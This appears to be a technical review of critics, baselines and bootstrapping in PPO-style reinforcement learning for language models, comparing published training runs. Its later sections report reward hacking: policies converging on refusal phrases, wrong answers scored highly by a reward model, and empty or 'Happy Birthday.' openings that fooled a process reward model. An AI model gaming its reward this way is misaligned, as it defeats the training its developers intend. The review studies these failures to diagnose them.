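With two candidates, the standard critic picked the wrong one about 40 percent of the time. With lambda at zero, PPO would have relied on that choice to decide which segment to reinforce.

These figures probably understate the critics' accuracy. If a segment leads to success half the time, an estimate from 32 continuations has a standard error of about 0.09. When two segments are nearly equal, which one counts as better depends largely on chance, and even an exact critic would often be marked wrong. Misordering two such segments would also do the policy little harm. The test shows that a standard critic often gets the order wrong, but top-1 accuracy counts a mistake on a near-tie the same as a serious one.

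### A better critic, used only as a baseline

Shan and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of critic. According to their list of settings and description of the algorithm, they computed the policy's advantages with lambda set to 1.0. Their argument that value estimates only act as a baseline therefore holds for their own runs, and the policy couldn't exploit the standard critic's poor ranking.

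After 200 training steps, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 50.39 percent with the standard critic and 51.90 percent with the reasoning critic. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 50.22 percent. Over three seeds, the standard critic's mean was 50.85 percent, but Shan and colleagues report only one run with the reasoning critic. Compared with that mean, the reasoning critic's gain is about one point, all of it from two contest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Its policy did slightly worse on the other four taken together.

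They conclude that better value modelling can produce a better policy. That may be true, but a single run is weak evidence. If the gain is real, it probably comes from less noisy updates. Each round of training with the reasoning critic also took about 2.1 times as much compute as with standard PPO.

### When a baseline does more harm than good

A sufficiently inaccurate critic can make PPO's updates noisier than they would be without a critic. Pan, Liu and colleagues (*EVPO*, 2026) worked out when this happens if lambda is one and there is a single reward at the end. They compared the critic with a simple alternative, the average return of the batch.

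Let $R$ be the part of the return's variance that remains even when the true value of the state is known. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's error, and $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states. If the critic's error is independent of the chance variation in returns, the advantage estimates have a variance of $R + P_A$ with the critic and $R + P_B$ with the batch average. The critic's explained variance, measured against observed returns, is then

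$$1 - \frac{R + P_A}{R + P_B} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}.$$

It is positive when the critic reduces the noise and negative when the critic adds to it.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the true value is 0.2 in half of the states and 0.8 in the other half. The true values have a variance of 0.09, and chance adds another 0.16. Even an exact critic has an explained variance of only 0.36, because no critic can predict the chance variation. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, its explained variance is zero, and PPO might as well use the average as its baseline. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the explained variance is −0.28, and the critic is a worse baseline than the average.

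This use of explained variance is more informative than the one Qi and colleagues warned about, where the targets consisted largely of the critic's own predictions. But overrating every state by 0.5 adds no variance to the critic's error, so explained variance can't detect the uniform errors that favour longer responses under bootstrapping. It can also be high on average when the critic makes a large error on a rare kind of text, and that error would be enough for a policy to exploit.

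To see whether critic noise matters in practice, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for roughly the first 150 steps. During this period, gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. This alone doesn't show that the critic caused these problems, since a policy may also perform poorly early on because it hasn't learned the task.

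Their interventions are better evidence. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the policy made learning faster and more stable. Replacing the critic with the batch average for the first 50 steps on Sokoban, or the first 25 on FrozenLake, had the same effect.

They also tested the effect of damaging a good critic. They trained a policy and critic on FrozenLake until performance levelled off, then continued training for 150 steps with random noise added to each of the critic's predictions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average state value was about 0.5. Performance fell further with each increase in noise, and the policy collapsed at 10.

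The noise was independent of the chosen tokens and lambda was one, so the expected gradient did not change. But the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so its variance was 100, compared with at most about 0.25 for the returns. PPO would need roughly 400 times as many samples to bring the gradient's variance back to its old level. A collapse after the critic becomes inaccurate is therefore poor evidence that the policy exploited the critic, because noise alone can cause a collapse.

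Pan and colleagues based an algorithm, also called EVPO, on this threshold. For each prompt, it uses the critic as the baseline when explained variance is positive and the average return otherwise. On Sokoban, its best success rate was 60.4 percent, against 31.4 for PPO and 15.6 for GRPO. On maths problems the rates were closer, at 41.6 percent for EVPO, 37.3 for PPO and 37.9 for GRPO. These are each method's best results during training, measured on only 32 problems or starting positions with 16 attempts each, so the smaller gaps may be partly luck. EVPO also has a theoretical weakness, because its choice of baseline depends on the returns in the same batch, and so slightly on the tokens being evaluated, much as GRPO's group mean does.

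### Comparing gradients with a reference

Measuring critic error does not show how much that error affects the policy. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the gradient itself in two simulated control tasks where they could compute an almost exact reference gradient.

In Pendulum, the policy swings up a pole with a single force, and in HalfCheetah it controls six joints of a running figure. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the policy received its whole reward at the end, as a language model usually does. PPO used length-adaptive GAE with an alpha of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, which gives a lambda of 0.95, 0.99 or 0.997 for 200 actions. The critic always trained on observed returns.

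Wei and colleagues saved the policy and critic every 500 updates. For each saved pair, they chose 256 starting states and ran the policy 8,192 times from each, about two million episodes. They averaged the resulting unbiased gradients and used the average as the true gradient. To check its accuracy, they computed the gradient separately from two halves of the data. The two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The average over all the data should be closer to the exact gradient, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.996.

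They then drew fresh batches and calculated the gradients that PPO and GRPO would have used on the same policy. They describe each method with two numbers. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine similarity between the method's average gradient and the true one. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from one episode divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is approximately

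$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ towards zero, but it cannot raise the result above $c$. For example, a bootstrapped method might have an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while an unbiased method has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000.

| Batch size | Bootstrapped method | Unbiased method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
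| 4,333 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The bootstrapped method gives the better gradient direction until the batch reaches about 4,300 episodes. Beyond that size, more episodes help it very little, while the unbiased method keeps improving.

The formula predicted the real measurements well. Wei and colleagues estimated both numbers from batches of 65,536 episodes and used them to predict the cosine similarity at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

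In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 to 5,000, for all three values of alpha and all three episode lengths. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of the 90 comparisons. Its alignment fell more during training with an alpha of 0.1 than with lighter bootstrapping.

Critic error almost certainly caused the drop in PPO's alignment. All episodes in a task had the same length, so length-adaptive GAE could not have introduced its own separate bias. These measurements therefore show that the bias in the error formula is real and that it grows with more bootstrapping.

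These measurements also help explain why people accept the bias. GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum it rose from 13 to 533. A longer episode spreads one reward over more actions, so it takes more samples to find out which actions mattered. With small batches, a biased gradient estimate can be closer to the true gradient than an unbiased one if it has less noise.

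### Whether the bias hurts training

If this account is right, heavily bootstrapped PPO should do well with small batches and fall behind with large ones. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. GRPO overtook PPO with an alpha of 0.1 in six of seven settings and tied it in the seventh. It overtook PPO with an alpha of 0.5 or 1.5 only in the shorter control tasks.

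For maths, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with three seeds for each setting. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, alpha 0.1 | PPO, alpha 0.5 | PPO, alpha 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

At the largest batch size, heavy bootstrapping scored a little over one point lower than the other methods. This fits a bias that more samples can't remove. But critic error may not be the only cause, because maths responses, unlike the control episodes, vary in length.

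The results also give little sign that the policy was exploiting its critic badly. With an alpha of 0.1, accuracy rose from 46.0 percent at a batch size of 256 to 46.9 percent at 4,096, while the untrained model scored 20.0 percent. If PPO consistently favoured worse text, larger batches should have made it do so more reliably and lowered accuracy. However, Wei and colleagues tested the best checkpoint from each run, which weakens this evidence. If a policy had learned well and then started to exploit its critic, these figures wouldn't show the later decline.

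They also trained Qwen3.5-4B to do computer tasks by typing commands, in sessions of up to 65,536 tokens. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048 sessions per batch. PPO with an alpha of 0.5 and 128 sessions per batch matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computing time. Each setting had only one training seed. No run used an alpha of 0.1, so they didn't test heavy bootstrapping in long sessions.

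Removing bootstrapping by setting lambda to 1 made almost no difference in the control tasks. At every batch size, PPO with this setting scored within 0.004 of PPO with an alpha of 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. So in those tasks the critic was about as useful when it served only as a baseline. Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison with language models.

The critic's accuracy also mattered little when bootstrapping was light. In the maths runs, the critics were normally given a reference solution. Wei and colleagues compared one of these with a critic given only the policy's inputs, using an alpha of 1.5. After step 100, the explained variance at the last token of a response was 0.97 for the critic with the solution and 0.53 for the other. Yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems at any batch size. This may be partly because the two critics were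 almost equally accurate near the start of a response.

### A biased direction is not yet exploitation

Alignment measures how far the average update points away from the true gradient, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a policy visits two states equally often, chooses between two equally likely tokens in each, and has a separate parameter for each state. The better token is worth 0.4 more than the other in both states. If the critic's errors shrink the estimated difference in the second state to 0.1, the alignment is only 0.86. PPO still favours the better token in both states, so the policy isn't exploiting the critic's errors.

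Now suppose the true differences are 0.4 and 0.1, and the critic changes the second to −0.02. The alignment is 0.96, much closer to perfect, but PPO now favours the worse token in the second state, which meets the strict test for exploiting the critic. Because alignment combines all states into one number, a policy can exploit the critic even under the method with higher alignment.

The fall in alignment during heavily bootstrapped training also has more than one possible explanation. The policy may have moved towards states that the critic overrates, or it may have improved, leaving smaller true differences in value between its actions, so that the same critic error changed the gradient's direction more. Wei and colleagues also measured each PPO variant on only one run per episode length, and they point out that a gradient at one fixed policy doesn't determine what happens over many updates.

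The size of the bias is harder to estimate for language models. Wei and colleagues measured some gradients in the maths task, at two checkpoints of one run with an alpha of 1.5, but they did so to study how many responses to sample per problem and didn't compare heavy and light bootstrapping. Their language-model runs also reused some slightly old samples and used an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, so the direction of a single gradient predicts progress less well than in the control tasks.

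A direct test would combine the two kinds of measurement. Researchers could sample several next steps from the same partial solution, using a language model trained with lambda below one, and estimate each step's true value from repeated continuations, as Shan and colleagues did. They could then check whether PPO's advantage estimates are higher on average for worse steps that lead to text the critic overrates than for better steps, and whether those worse steps become more common as training continues.

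## Training runs that compare baseline-only and bootstrapped critics

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this kind for a language model. But several groups have trained models with different values of lambda or different methods of training the critic, and some of those runs failed in informative ways.

Most of the runs use maths problems and a rule that checks the final answer, which makes it easier to tell critic exploitation from overfitting and instability. A policy that exploits its critic chooses worse continuations, so its training reward should stall or fall while its behaviour drifts in a direction predictable from the critic's errors. If the policy overfits, its training reward stays high and only its results on new problems get worse. If a run becomes unstable, the reward swings or collapses without that drift.

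### Building a stable critic in six steps

Qi and colleagues developed Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO, August 2026) by changing ordinary PPO one part at a time. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 1,500 rounds on the 1,460 problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of almost 1 on these problems, so failing to do so suggests a fault in the training method. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, a contest outside the training set, using 32 answers per problem.

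The first experiments used PPO with a lambda of one for both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets. The reward rose at first and then collapsed. Replacing PPO's clipping rule with the one from divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which limits how far a token's probability can move in absolute terms, made training stable. Lowering lambda to 0.99 made it unstable again, and the next experiments used that setting to stress-test further changes.

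The second step was to bound the critic, which had been predicting values below 0 and above 1. Qi and colleagues passed its output $z$ through an arctangent,

$$V_\phi(s) = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right),$$

which keeps every prediction between the lowest and highest possible reward. With this change, the policy trained stably at a lambda of 0.99, and its reward approached 1.

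Next they trained the critic on the final reward instead of a target that included its own predictions. The reward became steadier and rose faster. Explained variance fell from near one, a misleading value because a critic can reach it without predicting the reward. For a token 500 steps before the end of a response, with lambda at 0.99, the final reward makes up 0.7 percent of the bootstrapped target, and the critic's own predictions make up the rest. A critic could give each response a constant value unrelated to whether the answer is right, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses. If half of the answers are right, its explained variance is above 0.999 against the bootstrapped target but −0.36 against the actual rewards, so using this critic would be worse than using none.

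In the fourth step, they stopped normalizing the advantages. The training reward hardly changed, but accuracy on AIME 2025 declined less. In the fifth step, they gave the critic the reference answer but withheld it from the policy. The critic's explained variance rose and the policy learned faster, but the policy's AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined.

The last step compared values of lambda for the policy, without the reference answer and with all the other changes in place. A fixed lambda of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. A lambda of 1 avoided this fall but made training slower. Length-adaptive GAE with an alpha of 0.4 was faster than a lambda of 1 and lost less on AIME than a fixed 0.99, so they adopted it.

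Overfitting explains the decline at 0.99 better than critic exploitation does, although the decline appeared only with bootstrapping. The policy was solving more of the training problems than in the other runs, whereas choosing worse continuations would have made it solve fewer. In the run with the reference answer, the critic was more accurate but the decline came sooner, which also counts against exploitation. Overfitting would produce both results, because anything that speeds up learning on 1,460 problems also makes the policy run out of useful things to learn from them sooner.

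The instability at 0.99 in the first step is good evidence that critic error can damage a language model's training once the critic bootstraps. Only lambda had changed, so the critic's predictions must have caused the instability, either through the policy's advantages or through the critic's own targets. Bounding the predictions was enough to restore stability, which supports this explanation. The instability doesn't show whether the policy was exploiting the error, though. A critic that partly trains on its own out-of-range predictions can produce large errors that change from round to round, and a policy following them would change erratically without settling on any kind of text. Qi and colleagues don't report whether the responses that gained probability were the ones the critic overrated.

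They then tested the recipe on larger tasks, always with DPPO as the clipping rule. The comparison method also used observed returns as critic targets and length-adaptive GAE, so it differed from BPCO only in its unbounded critic and normalized advantages. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,300 maths problems, and with two 30-billion-parameter models. With one of the larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the comparison method stopped improving on AIME after the first 100 steps. On the larger problem set, removing the critic's bound slowed training, while restoring advantage normalization did only modest harm. Giving the critic the reference answer now improved AIME accuracy too, which fits with the earlier decline having come from too few problems.

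### Why PPO collapsed with nothing to exploit

The first BPCO run seems at first to count against the theory, because training collapsed even though lambda was one and the policy therefore had no critic errors to exploit. Truncated responses did not give it any either, because the run never used the critic to estimate the return beyond the cutoff.

The DPPO run changed only the clipping rule, keeping the model, problems, critic design, lambda and normalization the same, and the collapse went away. An inaccurate baseline was therefore not enough to cause the collapse. It may still have contributed, since noise from the critic might be harmless under one clipping rule and destructive under another.

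In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had already trained the same model on the same 1,460 problems without a critic, using the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline. Several methods still collapsed. Some of these had no clipping rule, and others clipped against token probabilities recalculated by the training software instead of those used to sample the tokens. DPPO reached a nearly perfect reward, but when the researchers changed a stable DPPO run to use the recalculated probabilities, it collapsed too.

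The researchers then looked for the smallest change that would stabilise an unclipped run. It was enough to block updates that had a negative advantage and had already lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5 percent of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The researchers suggest that heavily penalising high-probability tokens damages the model's knowledge.

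This does not quite explain the PPO collapse. If a token's probability has fallen by 0.5, it is at most half its original value, so PPO's ordinary clip would also block a further push downwards, as long as it uses the original sampling probabilities. The ordinary clip does allow a large shift in the probability of a very likely token. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80, for example, is a ratio of 0.81, just inside the usual limit. The closest critic-free match to the failed PPO run would be GRPO with the same clip. The researchers do not list it among the methods that collapsed on the small problem set, but they do name it as an example of instability or collapse in their larger experiments, on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

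Other work also finds collapses without a critic. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who devised the small test, attribute them to a gap between the probabilities computed by the text-generation and training software. They trace the gap to BF16, a number format with 7 fraction bits, and report that several critic-free algorithms trained more stably with FP16, which has 10. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes this diagnosis because its FP16 runs collapsed much like its BF16 runs until a learning-rate schedule stabilized them. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1.5-billion-parameter model stable for 6,000 updates without a critic, but found that replacing any component of their method with a common alternative degraded training or made it collapse.

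A critic could still have made the PPO collapse more likely. If it overrates a state, more of the tokens sampled there get negative advantage estimates, and negative updates were the dangerous ones in the critic-free runs. An unbounded critic that predicts 1.2 gives a negative estimate even to a token from a correct answer. This error averages out on the first step after sampling, but not always on later steps. Running PPO with a lambda of one, its ordinary clip and a bounded critic would test whether the critic contributed to the collapse. Qi and colleagues introduced the bound only after they had switched to DPPO and lowered lambda.

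The collapse therefore doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the average direction of an update.

PPO with a lambda of one doesn't always collapse. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them first. The runs used the ordinary clip with a limit of 0.2 and normalized advantages, but left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Reward and response length rose steadily at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model took about a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's model trained from the same base, and scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024 to the DeepSeek model's 47.0.

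The number of steps the policy takes per round probably matters a great deal here. Hu and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per round, 64 for each of 128 prompts. The critic took 12 steps per round, but the policy took only one before sampling again, so clipping never took effect. In the BPCO test, the policy took four steps on 1,024 responses. When Hu and colleagues let the policy take several steps per round, both reward and response length were lower. The two projects also differ in their models and in the number of problems, about 129,000 against 1,460, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with a collapse caused by reusing samples under a poor clipping rule.

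Hu and colleagues mention reward hacking in connection with the reward, not the critic. They rewarded only correct answers, and say that more complicated reward functions could have allowed hacking.

### A critic that underrated unfinished answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) report the closest published case of a critic's error changing a language model's behaviour in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then trained it on contest maths with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As is common in RLHF, they set lambda to 0.95 and started the critic from a trained reward model. The policy's responses soon became much shorter, and its AIME accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not favour short responses.

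Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to initializing the critic from the reward model. Because a reward model learns to score finished responses, it tends to give unfinished text a low score, and the earlier the text stops, the lower the score. A critic with the same weights therefore starts with values that are too low at the beginning of a response and rise as it goes on, even if the expected final score hasn't changed. GAE counts each rise as an improvement. The researchers plotted the advantages by position and found that they were more inflated for earlier tokens. They conclude that this made the policy favour early tokens, and so shorter responses.

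That explanation is incomplete because a bonus shared by every possible next token has no effect on average. For the policy to learn to stop early, the critic's error must affect stopping and continuing differently. It does when lambda is below one, because the estimated return for continuing then consists mostly of the critic's predictions for unfinished text, which are too low, while the estimate for stopping uses the real reward.

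Suppose the policy can answer at once, in a single token, and be right 30 percent of the time, or reason for another 1,000 tokens and be right half of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, the true returns are −0.4 and 0. The critic underrates the unfinished reasoning and predicts −0.6 for it. With lambda at 0.95, the final reward has practically no weight 1,000 tokens earlier, so PPO's estimate for reasoning is about −0.6. That is below the −0.4 for answering at once, so PPO trains the policy to answer at once. With lambda at one, it would train the policy to reason. The critic's error gives the action with the lower true return the higher average estimate, which is what the strict test for exploitation requires. The policy moves away from text that the critic underrates rather than toward text that it overrates, but only the relative error matters.

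The critic also corrected its errors slowly, because its targets in the baseline runs used a lambda of 0.95 too. The policy might have stopped writing long responses by the time a correction reached their early tokens.

The case is persuasive because repairing the critic repaired the policy. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy and trained the critic on the observed returns of the policy's responses before starting PPO, and the responses no longer collapsed in length. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported consistent results with the same base model. Plain PPO scored 5 percent on AIME 2024 and ended up answering directly without reasoning. Their full method scored 60 percent, but without the critic's pretraining, the collapse returned and the score never rose above about 11 percent.

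So an error in the critic changed the policy's behavior in the direction the error formula predicts, and led to fewer correct answers. I still would not call this proven exploitation, because such a critic can shorten responses in a second way.

The plain PPO run in *VAPO* averaged the loss over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so a token in a 500-token response counted four times as much as one in a 2,000-token response. If the critic underrates a state by 0.5, every token the policy samples there gets an extra 0.5 of advantage, but a token that leads to the shorter response has four times the weight. The extra advantage no longer cancels out, and PPO favours the shorter response. This could happen even with lambda at one, because it depends on the critic's error in the current state, not on its later predictions. When Yue and colleagues put this averaging back into their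 full method, the score fell only from 60 to 53, so it does limited harm when the critic is well trained. With a badly calibrated critic, either or both mechanisms could shorten responses.

One way to separate the possible causes would be to repeat the failed run with the uncorrected critic, a lambda of one for the policy, and every token counted equally. If the responses still collapsed, bootstrapping could not be the cause. Neither group reports such a run.

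Whatever the mechanism, this was not reward hacking. The policy's accuracy fell, and the reward was for accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues summarize their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), as raising the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but plain PPO scored 5.6 with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, while VC-PPO scored 49.0 with a limit of about 16,000. At the shorter limit, GRPO scored 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9, so most of VC-PPO's gain over plain PPO does not depend on the longer limit.

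In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues justify training the critic with a different lambda from the policy by arguing that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their own failed runs are evidence against this claim. Their derivation removes the critic's prediction for the current state, which is the baseline, but the predictions for later states remain in the last line, inside the estimated returns.

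### Bootstrapping with a better critic

*VAPO* is the best evidence that a policy can rely heavily on its critic without being misled by it. It trains the critic on observed returns and sets the policy's lambda according to response length, with an alpha of 0.05. At that alpha, the weight of the final reward halves with every 3.5 percent of the response between a token and the end, falling to about two billionths at the first token. The critic's predictions therefore determine almost all of the credit each token gets for most of a response.

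| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas for policy and critic | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive GAE | 45 |
| Full method | 60 |

The full method scored 60 or 61 in each of three runs, and none of them crashed. DAPO, a strong method without a critic, scored 50 from the same base model. If policies readily found and exploited a learned critic's errors, this setup should have done badly. Regular retraining on real outcomes seems to have kept the errors small, or at least removed them before the policy could gain much from them. The table supports this, since the largest losses came from leaving out the two steps that fit the critic to observed returns. But Yue and colleagues did not try a lambda of one for the policy, so it's unclear whether bootstrapping hurt performance.

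Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) bootstrap much more lightly in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, uses an alpha of 1.5 and trains the critic on observed returns. SAO trains on each response as soon as it is finished. This saves time when some tasks take far longer than others, but it means that many samples come from an older policy. They also used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

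In their experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, as in the DPPO run, a method's stability depended on how it handled old samples, and having a critic made little difference. Training collapsed after about 90 steps with *VAPO*'s recipe and after about 160 with standard GRPO, which has no critic. A stricter rule prevented the collapse by ignoring any token whose probability had moved outside a fixed range since sampling, whatever the sign of its advantage. With this rule, GRPO was stable and SAO trained for about 1,000 steps.

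The critic mattered more for the final score. SAO scored 97.3 percent on AIME 2025 and 74.8 on BeyondAIME, a harder set. With one critic update per policy step instead of two, it scored 95.0 and 69.8, and the critic's explained variance was clearly lower after about 400 steps. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the model scored 79.8 and 55.3, about where it had started. They also froze the critic's attention layers because its gradients were unusually large. Training those layers lowered the AIME score to 90.6 but left the BeyondAIME score almost unchanged at 74.5, so it is hard to say how much freezing them helps. A critic that learns more slowly is both noisier and more biased, and these scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

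### Why the best lambda differs

Results conflict on whether the policy should bootstrap. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a lambda of one (no bootstrapping) clearly beat 0.95. With a lambda of one, the reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. With 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length was erratic. In VC-PPO, where the critic was always trained on observed returns, a lambda of one did worst, scoring 29.4 on AIME against 41.9 for 0.99, 41.3 for 0.95 and 34.3 for 0.9.

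The critics were initialized very differently. Hu and colleagues gave theirs a random output layer and no pretraining, so a policy that bootstrapped from it would have been learning from nearly meaningless predictions early on. Yuan and colleagues had already trained theirs on the starting policy's responses. Noise may also matter. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 responses per policy step, so they had less need of the variance reduction that bootstrapping offers. Wei and colleagues likewise found heavy bootstrapping most useful with small batches.

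The VC-PPO scores also suggest that bootstrapping from a pretrained critic did not lead the policy to exploit the critic's errors badly, since a lambda of 0.95 scored 12 points higher than a lambda of one. The drop at 0.9 could be the point where the critic's errors begin to outweigh the reduction in noise, but it could also be chance, since each setting has only one score.

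## Observed reward hacking and whether a critic was to blame

Exploiting a critic's errors doesn't by itself raise the measured reward. If that reward rises while quality falls, the likely cause is a flaw in the reward, and blaming the critic requires more evidence.

### Hacking without a critic

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied hacking under three algorithms that have no critic: GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model then classed 42.6 percent of responses from the 2-billion-parameter model as reward hacking, and 18.3 percent from the 32-billion-parameter model.

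Some of these failures might have existed before reinforcement learning. To check, the researchers looked only at responses that earned more reward than the starting model's answer to the same question. The share of hacks among these responses was even higher in several settings, including this one, so training had disproportionately reinforced hacks.

Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test with a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent with GRPO, depending on model size, and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. With DAPO, it was 67.2 percent for the smallest model and 45.5 percent for one with 8 billion parameters. They suggest that GRPO resists hacking better because it normalizes rewards within each group, which dilutes extreme ones.

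These results show that reward hacking can occur without a critic. If PPO hacks more than GRPO on some task, the critic is not necessarily the reason, because GRPO and RLOO differ by at least 14 points here and neither has a critic.

### A hacked reward model at lambda of one

The clearest PPO case is *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter language model to combine three or four numbers into a target number. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could compare an exact reward with a learned reward model. They set lambda to one in all PPO runs.

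With the exact reward, accuracy kept rising. With the reward model, it rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. In a run without the paper's usual safeguards against drift, accuracy quickly dropped to zero. The problem was that the reward model gave positive scores to wrong solutions. In samples from that run, it gave 3.3 to a solution that reached 22 instead of 24 and 4.2 to one that reached 23. Two correct solutions got 6.0 and 8.9. Late in training, the policy tended to settle on wrong answers with moderate to high scores.

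The reward model had looked reliable before PPO training. When the researchers sampled five responses per puzzle from the starting policy and kept the one with the highest reward model score, the selected response was correct on 60 percent of the test puzzles. Selecting with the exact reward gave 61.9 percent. The reward model worked on responses from the starting policy but failed on the new kinds that emerged during PPO training.

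The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two PPO runs also used different learning rates, batch sizes and discounts. But the inflated scores are visible in the samples and are part of the return, and with lambda at one, the policy had no inflated critic prediction to exploit.

Bootstrapping from an accurate critic wouldn't have helped, because such a critic predicts the inflated scores. An inaccurate critic could delay a hack. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to a hack and 0.6 to an honest answer, and the critic correctly predicts 0.6 for the honest answer. The critic has been trained on few examples of the hack and predicts 0.5 at each of the 100 tokens that follow it. With lambda at 0.95, PPO estimates the hack's return at about 0.5 and favours the honest answer until the critic learns that the hack scores higher. With lambda at 1, PPO favours the hack from the start.

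The policy in this example meets the strict test for exploiting its critic, because PPO favours the action with the lower measured return. The policy also behaves better than it would with an accurate critic.

### Process reward models and baselines

A process reward model and a critic can both rate an unfinished answer. Training does very different things with the two ratings.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 after every step of a response. If training uses each score as a reward and adds them up, a three-step response gets 2.4 and a ten-step response gets 8, so the policy can increase its total reward by adding steps. If training rewards only the change in the score at each step, the intermediate scores cancel, and both responses get 0.8 minus the score at the start. PPO with a lambda of one also replaces the final score with the actual reward.

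In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps, then used the sum of its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mainly with RLOO. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the policy averaged about 30 percent on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training.

One of their examples shows the cause. A response had three planning steps followed by six steps that attempted a solution and made some mistakes. Each step's credit was the sum of the scores from that step onwards. The planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative credit. The policy could therefore score well by planning without solving anything, and it learned to do so.

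Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which a policy can't raise by adding more steps. Training then stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached a score of 49.3 percent. But at step 270 the policy began to hack this reward as well. It wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The process reward model scores only the text so far, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. (The truncation exploit similarly relies on a prediction for unfinished text being used in place of the final result.) Adding exact answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the score to 53.3 percent.

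*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same trivial responses from a policy trained only on a supervised process reward model. In a later run, the policy gave no trivial responses but still hacked the reward by writing its full solution as one long step.

Cheng and colleagues trace another hack to what they call an unsuitable baseline. In the version with this baseline, they subtracted the other responses' average score per step from every step's reward. The total subtracted therefore depended on how many steps the policy wrote, so the hack doesn't contradict the proof that baselines are harmless. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total score of 0.6. The response with one step gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while the response with five steps gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The policy learned to write a single enormous step.

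The proof requires a deduction that doesn't depend on the policy's next choice. Here the policy could reduce the total deduction by writing fewer steps, so the supposed baseline acted as a penalty on each step. By contrast, a critic with lambda set to one makes only one deduction from each token's return, however long the response becomes.

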